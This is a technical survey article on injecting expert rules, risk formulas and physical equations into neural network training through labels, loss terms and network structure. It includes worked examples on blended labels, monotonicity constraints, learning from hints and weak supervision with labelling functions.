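# Injecting symbolic domain knowledge into neural network training: labels, loss functions and network structure

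## Neural network training and the forms expert knowledge takes

Neural networks usually learn a task from examples alone. In many fields, though, people have already written down a good deal of what they know about the task. Hospitals have treatment guidelines and risk scores, physics has equations, and biology has its classification of species. Injecting symbolic domain knowledge into a network means using this knowledge alongside the examples during training. The knowledge is "symbolic" because it consists of rules or formulas in a notation that a computer can process. A domain theory is a set of such rules or formulas that describes what experts know about a task, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

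Injecting domain knowledge into neural networks goes back at least to 1989. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, count KBANN, a system from that year that turned a set of rules into a starting network, among the first of its kind. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*, found no accepted definition of domain knowledge beyond "information about the problem". For practical purposes, they defined it as information that someone can translate directly into a change to the data, the loss function or the model.

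### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and repeats this over several layers to produce an output. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, train one on the records of 270 patients, each described by 13 features such as age and type of chest pain. The output is the probability that the patient has heart disease. The last layer applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number z to one between 0 and 1. Even a small network with ten inputs, two intermediate layers of 100 units each and one output has 11,301 adjustable numbers.

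The correct answer attached to an example is its label, here whether the patient really had heart disease. A loss function measures how far a prediction lies from the label. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability of "yes", and the label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a patient who has the disease, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all examples small. It uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This only works if small changes in the weights change the loss. Counting wrong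 answers would not work because, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) points out, such a right-or-wrong loss has no meaningful gradient.

A network with a low loss on its training examples may still predict poorly on new ones. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree five, which can pass exactly through six points scattered around a parabola but is badly wrong outside their range. This is called overfitting, and it is the reason researchers judge a network on test data that was not used in training. Measures against overfitting are called regularisation. The most common, weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the loss, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the rest of the loss enough to offset the penalty.

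### A rule, a formula and an equation

Expert knowledge comes in several notations, and three of them cover most of what people have tried to put into networks.

Treatment guidelines naturally take the form of if-then rules, such as "if a patient is allergic to penicillin, do not prescribe amoxicillin." The "if" part may combine several conditions, and the "then" part requires or forbids something.

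Doctors also use arithmetic formulas. A risk score turns several measurements into one number, often with the same logistic function that ends the heart-disease network:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁·age + b₂·blood pressure + b₃·smoker))).

Here the coefficients b come from a statistical study of earlier patients. In an invented example, b₀ is −8, each year of age adds 0.07, each unit of blood pressure adds 0.02, and smoking adds 0.7. A 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140 has a risk of about 43%, and a non-smoker of the same age and blood pressure has a risk of about 27%.

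Physical equations are the third form. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to add prior knowledge to learning, gives the example of a falling object's height, y(t) = y₀ + v₀t + at², where y₀ is the starting height, v₀ is the starting speed and *a* is half the acceleration due to gravity. The survey groups inequalities with these equations. For example, water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as water nearer the surface. A cancer surgeon's experience that the number of affected lymph nodes rises with tumour size can also be written as an inequality.

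These forms differ widely in how much they determine. The risk formula gives an answer for every patient, though perhaps a rough one. The penicillin rule excludes one prescription for some patients and leaves everything else open. The falling-object equation does not determine the height at any moment without the starting height and speed, but it rules out every path that is not a parabola of the right curvature. The forms also overlap more than their notation suggests. For example, "Every shark is a fish" is a rule, but it can also be written as the inequality shark ≤ fish, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no.

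### Propositional rules, first-order rules and groundings

Logicians distinguish rules by what they can talk about. A propositional rule connects a fixed set of statements, each either true or false. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, use an example with three yes-or-no outputs:

(¬O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ O₃) ∧ (O₁ ∨ ¬O₂ ∨ O₃),

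where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or" and ∧ "and". Of the eight possible combinations of outputs, the formula excludes two, 100 and 010, and allows the other six.

A first-order rule contains variables, so it applies to all objects of some kind. Giunchiglia and colleagues take their example from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures. They write the fact that sharks are fish as ∀x (Shark(x) → Fish(x)), or "for every picture x, if x shows a shark, then x shows a fish". A prediction breaks this rule only if it includes "shark" without "fish", so a picture that the network labels as a teapot satisfies it trivially.

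A grounding of a rule is the rule with its variables replaced by particular examples or objects. "If picture 17 shows a shark, then picture 17 shows a fish" is one grounding of the shark rule, and a thousand pictures give a thousand groundings. The number grows quickly with more variables. Von Rueden and colleagues mention the rule that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. Among 100 people, this rule has a million groundings. Grounding turns a first-order rule into propositional ones, which a computer can check one at a time. But during training it can check only the groundings for the available examples, whereas a rule about "every picture" also covers pictures that nobody has taken yet.

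### Why add knowledge at all

Researchers usually add domain knowledge to training because they have too few labelled examples. *A prediction model for platinum-resistant recurrence of ovarian cancer*, a clinical study of cancers that return and no longer respond to platinum-based chemotherapy, had 214 patients from a single hospital. Its designers added known biological mechanisms of drug resistance because a model that relied only on data from so few patients risked fitting accidental patterns.

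The evidence that domain knowledge helps when labels are scarce is mixed. Buleshnyi and colleagues generated artificial tasks in which every correct answer obeys a known propositional constraint, and varied the number of training examples. In one variant, after training, a solver replaced each forbidden prediction with the nearest permitted one. This raised accuracy over a plain network by 5.3% with 80 examples, 6.1% with 400 and only 1.7% with 16,000, so the benefit shrank once data were plentiful. A method that applied the constraint during training gained 0.8% with 80 examples, which is within the margin of error, and fell 1.3% behind the plain network with 16,000. A more flexible network, which never saw the constraint but predicted the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, beat both methods at every size. A better-chosen network can therefore learn some of what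 a rule supplies. The experiments did not include penalties in the loss function, the most common way of using rules in training, so they do not settle how much that approach helps.

Accidental patterns are a problem in larger collections too. Hanada describes a set of pictures that contains a few white dogs and no white cats, from which a network may learn that white means dog. In another set, the only animals photographed on snow are huskies, so the network may label a fox in the snow a dog. Weight decay helps when the false pattern covers only a few pictures, because learning the pattern then lowers the loss very little. It should help much less when the pattern runs through most of the data. The examples then contain no evidence of the mistake, so somebody who knows that snow is irrelevant has to correct it.

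Networks also need expert knowledge for rare cases, for a similar reason. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis as a field where a network may decide badly in situations absent from its training data. A guideline can cover a drug reaction that appears in one patient in ten thousand, even if no such patient is in the data. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026), which presents a method for enforcing rules on a network's outputs, adds that physical laws, laboratory protocols and experts' rules of thumb generally stay valid when the data change. The patterns a network finds in one hospital's records may not hold at another hospital.

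Finally, some rules must be followed whether or not they make predictions more accurate. Von Rueden and colleagues mention natural laws and regulatory or safety guidelines, and Giunchiglia and colleagues expect that writing a specification of requirements will become a standard step in building learning systems, as it is for other software. Training only on examples that obey a rule does not ensure that the network will obey it. In one setting of the artificial tasks, every training example obeyed the constraint, but the plain network still broke it in about 10% of its predictions. The flexible network reduced this to about 1%, which may be low enough for tagging photographs but hardly for prescribing drugs.

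Expert rules can act as soft or hard constraints. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss when the network breaks the rule, but the network may still break it if that lowers the rest of the loss. A hard constraint is a rule that the network's output cannot violate. Somebody who only wants better accuracy may prefer a soft constraint, particularly if the rule has exceptions. A penalty is not enough for a legal or safety requirement, because it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule for the next patient.

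### Why it is difficult

Logical rules are hard to combine with gradient descent because a prediction either breaks a rule or doesn't. Suppose a network outputs 0.8 for "shark" and 0.4 for "fish", and any score above 0.5 counts as a yes. This prediction breaks the rule that every shark is a fish. If a small change in the weights raises "fish" to 0.41, the prediction still breaks the rule. The number of broken rules, like the number of wrong answers, therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

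The common remedy is to replace "and", "or" and "if-then" with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge (2017)* argues that this makes logical sentences lose their precise meaning. For example, if "and" becomes multiplication and "this is a shark" has the value 0.5, then "this is a shark and this is a shark" has the value 0.25, although the two sentences mean the same thing. According to *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints (2021)*, hard constraints commonly require a special optimisation procedure, which reaches a solution only under suitable conditions. One such procedure solves a series of problems with soft constraints and ever larger penalties.

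The other difficulty is that the knowledge can be wrong or incomplete. Von Rueden and colleagues illustrate everyday knowledge with the rule that an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird. The rule wrongly includes butterflies, and it doesn't cover penguins, which are birds but don't fly. Clinical rules are more careful, but they too have exceptions and gaps. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics (2025)* argues that knowledge which completely contradicts the data is likely to make the network less useful, while knowledge that is easily learned from the data is redundant. Useful knowledge is correct and hard to see in the examples, but this also makes it the hardest kind to check against them, so an error in it can easily go unnoticed.

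### Where knowledge can enter

A rule can be built into a network's labels, loss function or structure. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine (2025)* uses the example of an alarm that should sound for a burglary or an earthquake, with a camera and a seismic sensor as inputs. One could apply the rule to each past recording and use the result as its label. One could also train the network to predict burglary, earthquake and alarm separately, and add a penalty to the loss when the three predictions violate the rule. A third option is for the network to predict only burglary and earthquake, with a final step that computes the alarm from them by the rule. Labels provide instance-level knowledge because the network receives only a single value for each recording, whereas the other two methods provide structure-level knowledge, the rule itself.

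## What separates instance-level from structure-level knowledge

The distinction between instance-level and structure-level knowledge comes from *Developing Knowledge-enhanced Chronic Disease Risk Prediction Models from Regional EHR Repositories* (2017), by Mei, Xia and colleagues. They trained neural networks to predict heart attacks, strokes and related diseases in people with diabetes, using health records from one Chinese city and an American risk formula that fitted the local patients poorly. In the discussion section, they conceded that their methods needed "instance-level knowledge labels", meaning a risk score calculated for each patient. They thought "structure-level knowledge injection" was more attractive, and suggested that in a clinic it might mean projecting a treatment guideline or a risk formula directly into the network's learning. They did not build such a system or define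 the two terms further.

Mei and colleagues sort methods by whether knowledge enters through the input features, the objective function (the total loss that training reduces) or the output labels. They put both their own per-patient methods and their one example of structure-level injection under objective functions. That example is a network that Stewart and Ermon trained on physical equations, such as those of free fall, without labelled examples. Both kinds of method change the loss function under this classification, so that change cannot be what separates instance-level from structure-level knowledge.

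### A score in the loss function is a change of label

For a single patient, the loss that Mei and colleagues print for one of their networks is

(1 − π)·ℓ(y, p) + π·ℓ(s, p).

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, y is the patient's actual outcome, s is the score from the risk formula and p is the network's prediction. The weight π, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the score counts.

An invented formula shows what this loss does:

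risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(−6 + 0.05·age + 0.02·blood pressure))).

For a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, the terms −6, 3 and 3 cancel, so the score is 0.5. Suppose this patient stayed healthy, so y is 0, and π is 0.4. The loss seems to pull the network towards two targets, 0 and 0.5. In fact there is only one target. Cross-entropy is linear in the label y, so the two parts of the loss combine:

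(1 − π)·ℓ(y, p) + π·ℓ(s, p)
= −[((1 − π)y + πs) log p + (1 − (1 − π)y − πs) log(1 − p)]
= ℓ((1 − π)y + πs, p).

The last line is ordinary cross-entropy with the single blended label (1 − π)y + πs. For the healthy 60-year-old, this label is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the network predicts 0.3, both forms of the loss equal about 0.526. The two forms are equal for every prediction, so they have the same gradients and train the same network. One could replace the outcomes in the patient table with blended labels, delete the risk formula and train with the usual loss. The score therefore changes the labels, even though it appears in the loss function.

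Wang, Ye and He (2021), in *Kullback-Leibler-Based Discrete Relative Risk Models for Integration of Published Prediction Models*, used a version of this blend to predict deaths after kidney transplants from a small local dataset and a published survival score. They replaced each observed outcome with (observed + λ·predicted)/(1 + λ), which is the blended label with π = λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 only the local data count, and as λ grows the result approaches the published score. They derived the blend from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a fixed score, this divergence differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so choosing one over the other doesn't affect training.

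The identity also holds for squared error, again up to a constant, but not for absolute error, which would pull the prediction for the healthy 60-year-old to 0 instead of 0.2. It also assumes that the network makes one prediction. Although the printed loss has a single p, the text of the 2017 paper describes a network in three parts, where one predicts the score, another processes the patient's data, and the last combines their outputs to predict the outcome. In that design the score and the outcome are labels for different outputs, so they don't blend, but the knowledge is still supplied as one number per patient.

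Instance-level knowledge has a practical advantage here, because it requires only the formula's answers. In *External Risk Prediction Informed Bayesian Survival Analysis*, Jeon, Huang and colleagues (2026) penalise a statistical model of advanced prostate cancer for disagreeing with online calculators, which return a survival probability for each patient without revealing the model behind it. Their penalty is the limit of an older technique, in which statisticians invent patients, give them outcomes that agree with the calculator and add them to the real data. The limit is reached as the number of invented patients grows. For example, with a thousand invented copies of the 60-year-old, about half of them ill, the average loss is close to ℓ(0.5, p). Jeon and colleagues use this limit to explain why the benefit of invented patients levels off after a certain number.

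### What a wrong formula costs

Suppose the true risk for local 60-year-olds with a blood pressure of 150 is 0.3, so the formula is too high by 0.2. With π = 0.4, those who fall ill get a blended label of 0.8 and the others get 0.2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, here 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. In general, if the true probability is q, a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data will predict (1 − π)q + πs, and therefore

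prediction − q = π(s − q).

The prediction stays wrong by π times the formula's error, however many patients the hospital adds.

With few patients, this bias may be worth accepting. If the hospital has only ten such patients, the share who fall ill varies a lot by chance. Using that share as the prediction gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 14 percentage points, and blending in the formula reduces it to about 12. With a thousand such patients, the error is about 1.4 points without the formula and 8 with it. The best weight is

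π* = v/(v + (s − q)²), where v = q(1 − q)/n

and n is the number of patients. This is about 0.34 for ten patients and 0.005 for a thousand, so a fixed weight that helps a small clinic can do serious damage in a large one.

A similar result holds in the Cox model, the standard statistical model for the time until an event such as a diagnosis. In *Incorporating External Risk Information with the Cox Model under Population Heterogeneity*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) proved that some range of weights on an outside score reduces the mean squared error of the model's coefficients even when the score is wrong. To remove the bias, they let the weight shrink faster than 1/√n as the data grow. They tested the method by combining a published genetic score for prostate cancer, developed on men of European ancestry, with local data from 1,036 men of African ancestry. The published score had a C-index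 (the chance of ranking two patients in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.54, a model trained only on the local data reached 0.49, and the combination reached 0.68. The best combination gave the published score about three times the weight of the local data. The gain may be overstated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the 10,000 genetic variants in their model before setting test patients aside. Still, the result suggests that a poor score can improve a model trained on even poorer local data.

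The obvious safeguard is to choose the weight from the data. In the kidney study, Wang, Ye and He used cross-validation, which tries several weights and keeps the one that predicts best on local patients left out of the training. When they simulated local data from a model quite unlike the published one, they got a λ at or near zero. By contrast, Mei and colleagues set π to 0.653, the formula's AUC on their patients. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who fell ill above a random one who did not. It is a strange choice of weight, because halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but make every probability wrong. Even a well-chosen weight applies to all patients alike, so it cannot account for a formula that works for old patients but not for young ones.

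### The same knowledge as a relation

The invented formula also implies that, at any given age, risk rises with blood pressure. One can keep only this relation and require that, of two patients of the same age, the one with the higher blood pressure never has the lower predicted risk. This is much weaker than the formula but safer, because it holds as long as higher blood pressure really is worse, even if the numbers −6, 0.05 and 0.02 are all wrong for the local population.

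Training can enforce the relation with a penalty such as

max(0, p(age, pressure) − p(age, pressure + 10)),

which is positive only when the predicted risk falls as pressure rises. Suppose the network predicts 0.40 for a 60-year-old at a pressure of 150 and 0.35 at 160. The penalty is 0.05, and training can remove it by lowering the 0.40, raising the 0.35 or doing some of both. The relation doesn't determine either number, so no fixed label for either patient can replace it. This is the difference that the 2017 classification obscures. A loss term with a score amounts to new labels, but a loss term with a relation between predictions generally doesn't.

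Some logical rules reduce to labels. The rule against giving amoxicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy sets the correct output for each of them to 0. The natural penalty, −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of prescribing amoxicillin, is the cross-entropy for that label. The rule that every shark is a fish is different because it connects two outputs, so training can correct a violation by either lowering the predicted probability of "shark" or raising that of "fish". Writing knowledge as a rule therefore doesn't make it structural. If the input alone determines the correct output, training on the rule adds nothing that labels could not provide.

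One can also put the whole formula inside the network and let the data correct it:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(−6 + 0.05·age + 0.02·blood pressure + g))),

where g is the output of an ordinary neural network that receives the patient's data. If g is 0, the prediction is the formula's. For the 60-year-olds whose true risk is 0.3, g has to be about −0.85, and with enough data training will find that value. The permanent error of 0.08 from the blended label disappears, because the formula is now a starting point and no longer competes with the outcomes.

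However, the correction can override useful properties of the formula. If g falls by more than 0.02 for each unit increase in blood pressure, the predicted risk falls as pressure rises, even though the network still contains the formula. Keeping a relation in which risk rises with pressure therefore requires restricting g as well.

von Rueden and colleagues describe a close relative of this design that doesn't require access to the formula. Engineers run a simulation for each example and give the result to the network as an additional input, so that the network learns the discrepancy between simulation and reality. A hospital could do the same with an online calculator. It would then have to run the calculator for every new patient, whereas a network trained on blended labels no longer needs it.

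### A patient unlike any in the data

The versions differ most for patients outside the range of the training data. Suppose everyone in the data is aged 40 to 70, with a blood pressure of 110 to 170, and the next patient is 85 with a pressure of 210. The formula gives this patient a risk of 92%.

A network trained on blended labels may predict something quite different. None of its labels concern such a patient, and two networks that agree on all the training patients can disagree completely on this one. One could invent some 85-year-olds and label them with the formula's scores, which would help with those cases but not necessarily with others. The penalty on decreases in predicted risk has the same weakness, since training checks it only at chosen inputs. Those inputs can be chosen more freely, though, because the check requires neither an outcome nor a score.

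One can ensure that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises by building the network so that every path from blood pressure to the output has positive weights and passes only through increasing functions. An 85-year-old's predicted risk at 210 is then at least as high as at 170, whatever the network has learned. But this constrains only how the two predictions compare, so a network that wrongly predicts 5% at both pressures still satisfies the relation.

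Building in the formula gives a number, but the correction g is a network and may be inaccurate so far from the data. If g is −2 for this patient, the risk drops from 92% to 61%. A designer can prevent this by limiting g to between −1 and 1, which keeps the prediction between 81% and 97% whatever the weights.

Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the formula. The study behind it may have included hardly any 85-year-olds, in which case 92% is also an extrapolation. If their true risk were 60%, g would have to be about −2.04, which is outside the limit. The network could then never reach the right answer, even if the hospital collected data on thousands of 85-year-olds. With blended labels and a π of 0.4, the same data would bring the prediction down to about 73%, which is still wrong but closer than 81%, the lowest prediction the limit allows.

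### What is specified and where it is enforced

The terms "instance-level" and "structure-level" conflate two distinctions. The first is whether the knowledge specifies a value for a single prediction or a relation that predictions must satisfy. The second is whether training enforces the knowledge only at the sampled inputs or the network's construction enforces it for every possible input. The blood-pressure example has a version for each combination.

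| | Enforced at sampled inputs | Enforced by construction |
|---|---|---|
| **Value** | Blended label, such as 0.2 for the healthy 60-year-old | Formula inside the network, with a correction limited to between −1 and 1 |
| **Relation** | Penalty wherever the predicted risk falls as pressure rises | Only positive weights on the paths from blood pressure to risk |

The blended label and the positive weights are clear cases of instance-level and structure-level knowledge, respectively, and they differ on both questions. However, structure-level knowledge often doesn't guarantee that the trained network will obey the relation. For example, the penalty on falling risk expresses the relation itself, but only as a soft constraint.

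Enforcing a relation at sampled inputs has a different advantage in that the inputs need no labels. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* uses the rule that exactly one of several classes is correct. The rule doesn't identify the correct class for an unlabelled picture, but a network that gives high probabilities to both "cat" and "truck" breaks it. The rule can therefore provide a training signal from large collections of unlabelled pictures. A risk score can also supply targets for patients whose outcomes are unknown, but only if there is a formula that produces a number for each patient.

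Sampling is harder for rules about several objects. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2025), a review of 117 methods for putting symbolic knowledge into learning systems, found that methods based on logical formulas often require groundings, which add computation and make rules about recursive or infinite structures difficult to express. For instance, a rule about all possible family trees has no finite list of groundings to train on.

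### How published classifications divide the methods

Most classifications sort methods by where they change the training process. Mei and colleagues list the objective function, input features (such as the risk score as an extra column of data) and output labels. Their "output labels" are a finished model's predictions, which one combines with the formula's score by voting or averaging, not the labels used in training. *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* makes a similar three-way division in a system for predicting outcomes from treatment records.

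One constraint in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) lowers the truth value of positive cases when a patient received antibiotics within two hours of surgery. Changing the label could have a similar effect, because the constraint depends only on the patient's record and pushes one output in one direction. However, the constraint belongs to the group that refines predictions.

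Dash and colleagues say they divide methods into data, loss function and model for "ease of exposition", and they expect people to combine the three in practice. Their caution about the division seems right, since we can use the algebra above to move a method from the loss function to the data without changing the trained network.

Von Rueden and colleagues list four places where knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of functions that the network can represent, the learning algorithm and the final check of the result. They describe a knowledge-based loss term as one that depends only on the inputs and the learned function, and so needs no labels. A penalty on falling risk fits this description, but so does ℓ(s, p), because the score s follows from the patient's age and blood pressure. The description therefore doesn't separate values from relations.

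Their scheme comes closer to the 2017 distinction when it classifies the form of the knowledge. It separates differential equations, which are compact mathematical models, from simulation results, which are the numbers obtained by solving such models for particular cases. But an equation can be converted into a list of numbers before it reaches the network, so the form in which experts wrote the knowledge doesn't determine the form the network receives.

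Ciatto and colleagues distinguish three strategies: building part of the network to mirror the knowledge, changing the loss function to penalise violations, and embedding, which turns the knowledge into arrays of numbers that serve as input. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) use nearly the same division in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, under the names structural constraining, loss constraining and embedding, and note that the field has no universally accepted taxonomy. Embedding is not in the table above because it gives the network information without enforcing anything. Ciatto and colleagues also class physics formulas as "expert knowledge", which somebody must first turn into generated data. This classification is too narrow, since the network with a built-in risk formula uses the formula directly.

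Classifying a method by where its knowledge enters is especially misleading when that knowledge passes through more than one network. *Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Instillation*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, builds a separate "knowledge network" whose connections follow a set of rules, for example that a mammal that eats meat is a carnivore. It trains this network together with an ordinary one, adds a penalty when the two disagree about a training example, and afterwards keeps only the ordinary network. The paper describes the rules as encoded by structure, which is true of the knowledge network. The ordinary network, however, receives only the knowledge network's predictions for each training example, and nothing in its connections prevents it from classifying a meat-eating mammal as a herbivore.

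## Knowledge supplied as labels on examples

The simplest way to put a rule into a network is to apply the rule to each training example and use the result as the label. The network and the loss function stay the same, so any training software will work. This method works directly for a rule that gives a definite answer for every example. But many expert rules only relate one answer to another, and others cover only some of the examples and are wrong about a few of those. Researchers have found ways to turn these rules into training examples too.

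### Hints and virtual examples

Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, used the word "hint" for any known property of the function that a network is supposed to learn. Credit decisions provide an example, which Abu-Mostafa (1995) described for readers of *Scientific American*. If two applicants differ only in salary, a program that approves the lower-paid one must also approve the higher-paid one. To train on this hint, one generates pairs of applicants who are identical except for salary and runs both through the network. If x is the lower-paid applicant, x′ the higher-paid one and g the network's output, the pair adds to the loss

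(g(x) − g(x′))² if g(x) > g(x′), and 0 otherwise.

Abu-Mostafa called such a pair a virtual example. The applicants can be imaginary because the penalty compares two outputs and doesn't depend on the right decision for either person. A virtual example therefore specifies how the outputs should be related but includes no labels. Despite its name, it is structure-level knowledge enforced at sampled inputs, like the penalty on predicted risks that fall as blood pressure rises.

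Some hints produce labels. Suppose that reversing the sign of every input also reverses the sign of the answer. A recorded example with the answer 1 then gives another example, with reversed inputs and the answer −1. Abu-Mostafa (1994) called this a duplicate example in *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints*. Creating one requires an original example with a known answer, but ordinary software can train on it without changes.

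The same paper tested a hint in trading the US dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc. The hint was that if a pattern in the dollar's price against the mark predicts a rise in the dollar, the same pattern in the mark's price against the dollar predicts a rise in the mark. The networks received the closing prices of the previous 21 days, trained on 500 days and traded on the next 253. Over more than 150 runs per currency, the average annual return after transaction costs was about 5% without the hint and 10% with it.

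Abu-Mostafa tested whether the symmetry hint helped because it was true or because any additional restriction might reduce overfitting. Networks trained with a "noise" hint, which gave random target outputs for the same inputs, had returns close to those of networks trained without a hint. A false hint, which asserted the opposite of the symmetry, made returns worse than no hint. The gain therefore seems to come from the content of the hint. The returns themselves are weaker evidence, since all the tests fell between 1988 and 1990.

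### Labelling functions that vote

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, developed a method for using rules that are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Experts write labelling functions, short programs that vote yes or no on an example or abstain. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a scientific article states that a gene causes a disease. A labelling function might look up the gene and the disease in a database, or search the sentence for the word "causes".

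The experts run all their functions on many unlabelled examples, and a statistical model then estimates how reliable each function is. In its simplest version, the model assumes that a function votes on a share β of the examples and that a share α of its votes are correct. For any example, the function votes correctly with probability βα, wrongly with probability β(1 − α), and abstains with probability 1 − β. The model also assumes that the functions err independently of each other. Fitting the model means finding the values of α and β that make the observed votes most probable.

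It may seem impossible to estimate accuracy without a single correct answer, but the rates at which functions agree can be enough. In an invented example, three functions vote on every sentence: a database lookup with an accuracy of 0.9, a keyword rule with 0.7, and a rule based on the distance between the two names with 0.6. The lookup and the keyword rule agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Similarly, the lookup and the distance rule agree on 58% of sentences, and the keyword and distance rules on 54%. For any two independent functions,

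2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1).

The three agreement rates give 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08 for these products. The votes alone are therefore enough to calculate (2α − 1)² for the lookup as 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64, so α is either 0.9 or 0.1. If it were 0.1, all three functions would be wrong more often than right, so choosing 0.9 requires assuming that experts do better than guessing.

Now suppose that the lookup votes yes on a sentence and the other two functions vote no. If yes and no are equally common overall, the probability of yes is

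(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4)/(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.108/0.150 = 0.72.

A majority vote would have labelled this sentence "no". Without the lookup's vote, the probability of yes would be only 0.22.

The network then trains on the weighted average of the losses for both possible answers, 0.72·ℓ(1, p) + 0.28·ℓ(0, p), which equals the loss for the single label 0.72, just as with blended risk scores. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also combines two sources, logical rules and unreliable labels from crowd workers, into one blended target per example.

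These estimates depend heavily on the functions' errors being independent. If an expert replaces the distance rule with a second copy of the keyword rule, the two copies always agree, so the same calculation gives both an accuracy of 1 and the lookup only 0.66. The worst rule then overrides the best one. Ratner and colleagues let experts declare such dependencies, which raised the F1 score by 2.3 points in a task of finding disease names. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model finds).

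A low correlation between labelling functions does not prove that they make mistakes independently. *SALUS* (2026), which uses labelling functions to find errors in benchmarks for database queries, reports an average correlation of 0.081 between functions that use different kinds of evidence. But if yes and no were equally common, two functions with an accuracy of 0.9 and independent mistakes would have a correlation of 0.64, because both usually match the truth. A correlation as low as 0.081 may therefore mean that the functions are weak.

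### What the votes achieve

Ratner and colleagues compared their method with an older system in which experts put the labelling functions in order and the first vote became the label. Both systems used the same functions and trained an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word.

| Task | Labelling functions | Examples with at least one vote | F1, first vote wins | F1, probabilistic labels |
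|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40 | 29.4% | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Genomics | 146 | 53.6% | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Pharmacogenomics | 7 | 7.7% | 37.2 | 42.2 |

Both systems had the experts' knowledge, so the gains measure only the benefit of weighting the votes better. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to measuring the value of that knowledge. Models trained with the paper's software for labelling functions came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled collections. In a user study, experts who wrote labelling functions built models 2.8 times faster than experts who labelled by hand, and their models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

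The table also shows the main weakness of labels, their limited coverage. In pharmacogenomics, more than 92% of the examples received no vote, so the network had to generalize from the few that did. If every covered "yes" sentence contains the word "causes", the network may learn only that word and miss the same sentences the rule misses.

The theory does not help much with this problem. Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error falls with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it would with hand-labelled ones. One condition is that, given the votes, an example's other features provide no further information about its class. The features would then be useless for predicting the classes of examples without votes, but a network is usually trained to classify those examples from their features.

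### Labelling functions written by language models

Writing good labelling functions takes expert time, and researchers now also use language models to write them. In *EvoPool*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose functions over several rounds. After each round, they tested the functions on a small labelled set and removed those that were inaccurate, redundant or harmful to the combined result. On four text-classification tasks, they compared the surviving functions with ones written by people. The scores below are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

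| Task | Human-written functions | Model-written, majority vote | Model-written, trained combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Bank customers' requests | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chemical–protein relations | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Legal clauses | 0.56 | 0.36 | not used |

With a majority vote, the language model's functions did about as well as those written by people on three tasks and much worse on legal clauses. Most of the advantage in the last column seems to come from the combiner, a small classifier trained on the labelled set that receives both the text and the votes. On chemical–protein relations, this classifier reached 0.46 from the text alone, so the functions added about 0.12. Xu and colleagues did not use the combiner for legal clauses because several clause types had fewer than ten labelled examples.

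Functions that a language model writes in a single attempt are often much worse. In a fact-checking task with three possible answers, the functions from one such method, DataSculpt, labeled only 5% of the examples. Those from another, Alchemist, labeled every example but were correct only about a third of the time, the same score as always giving the same answer.

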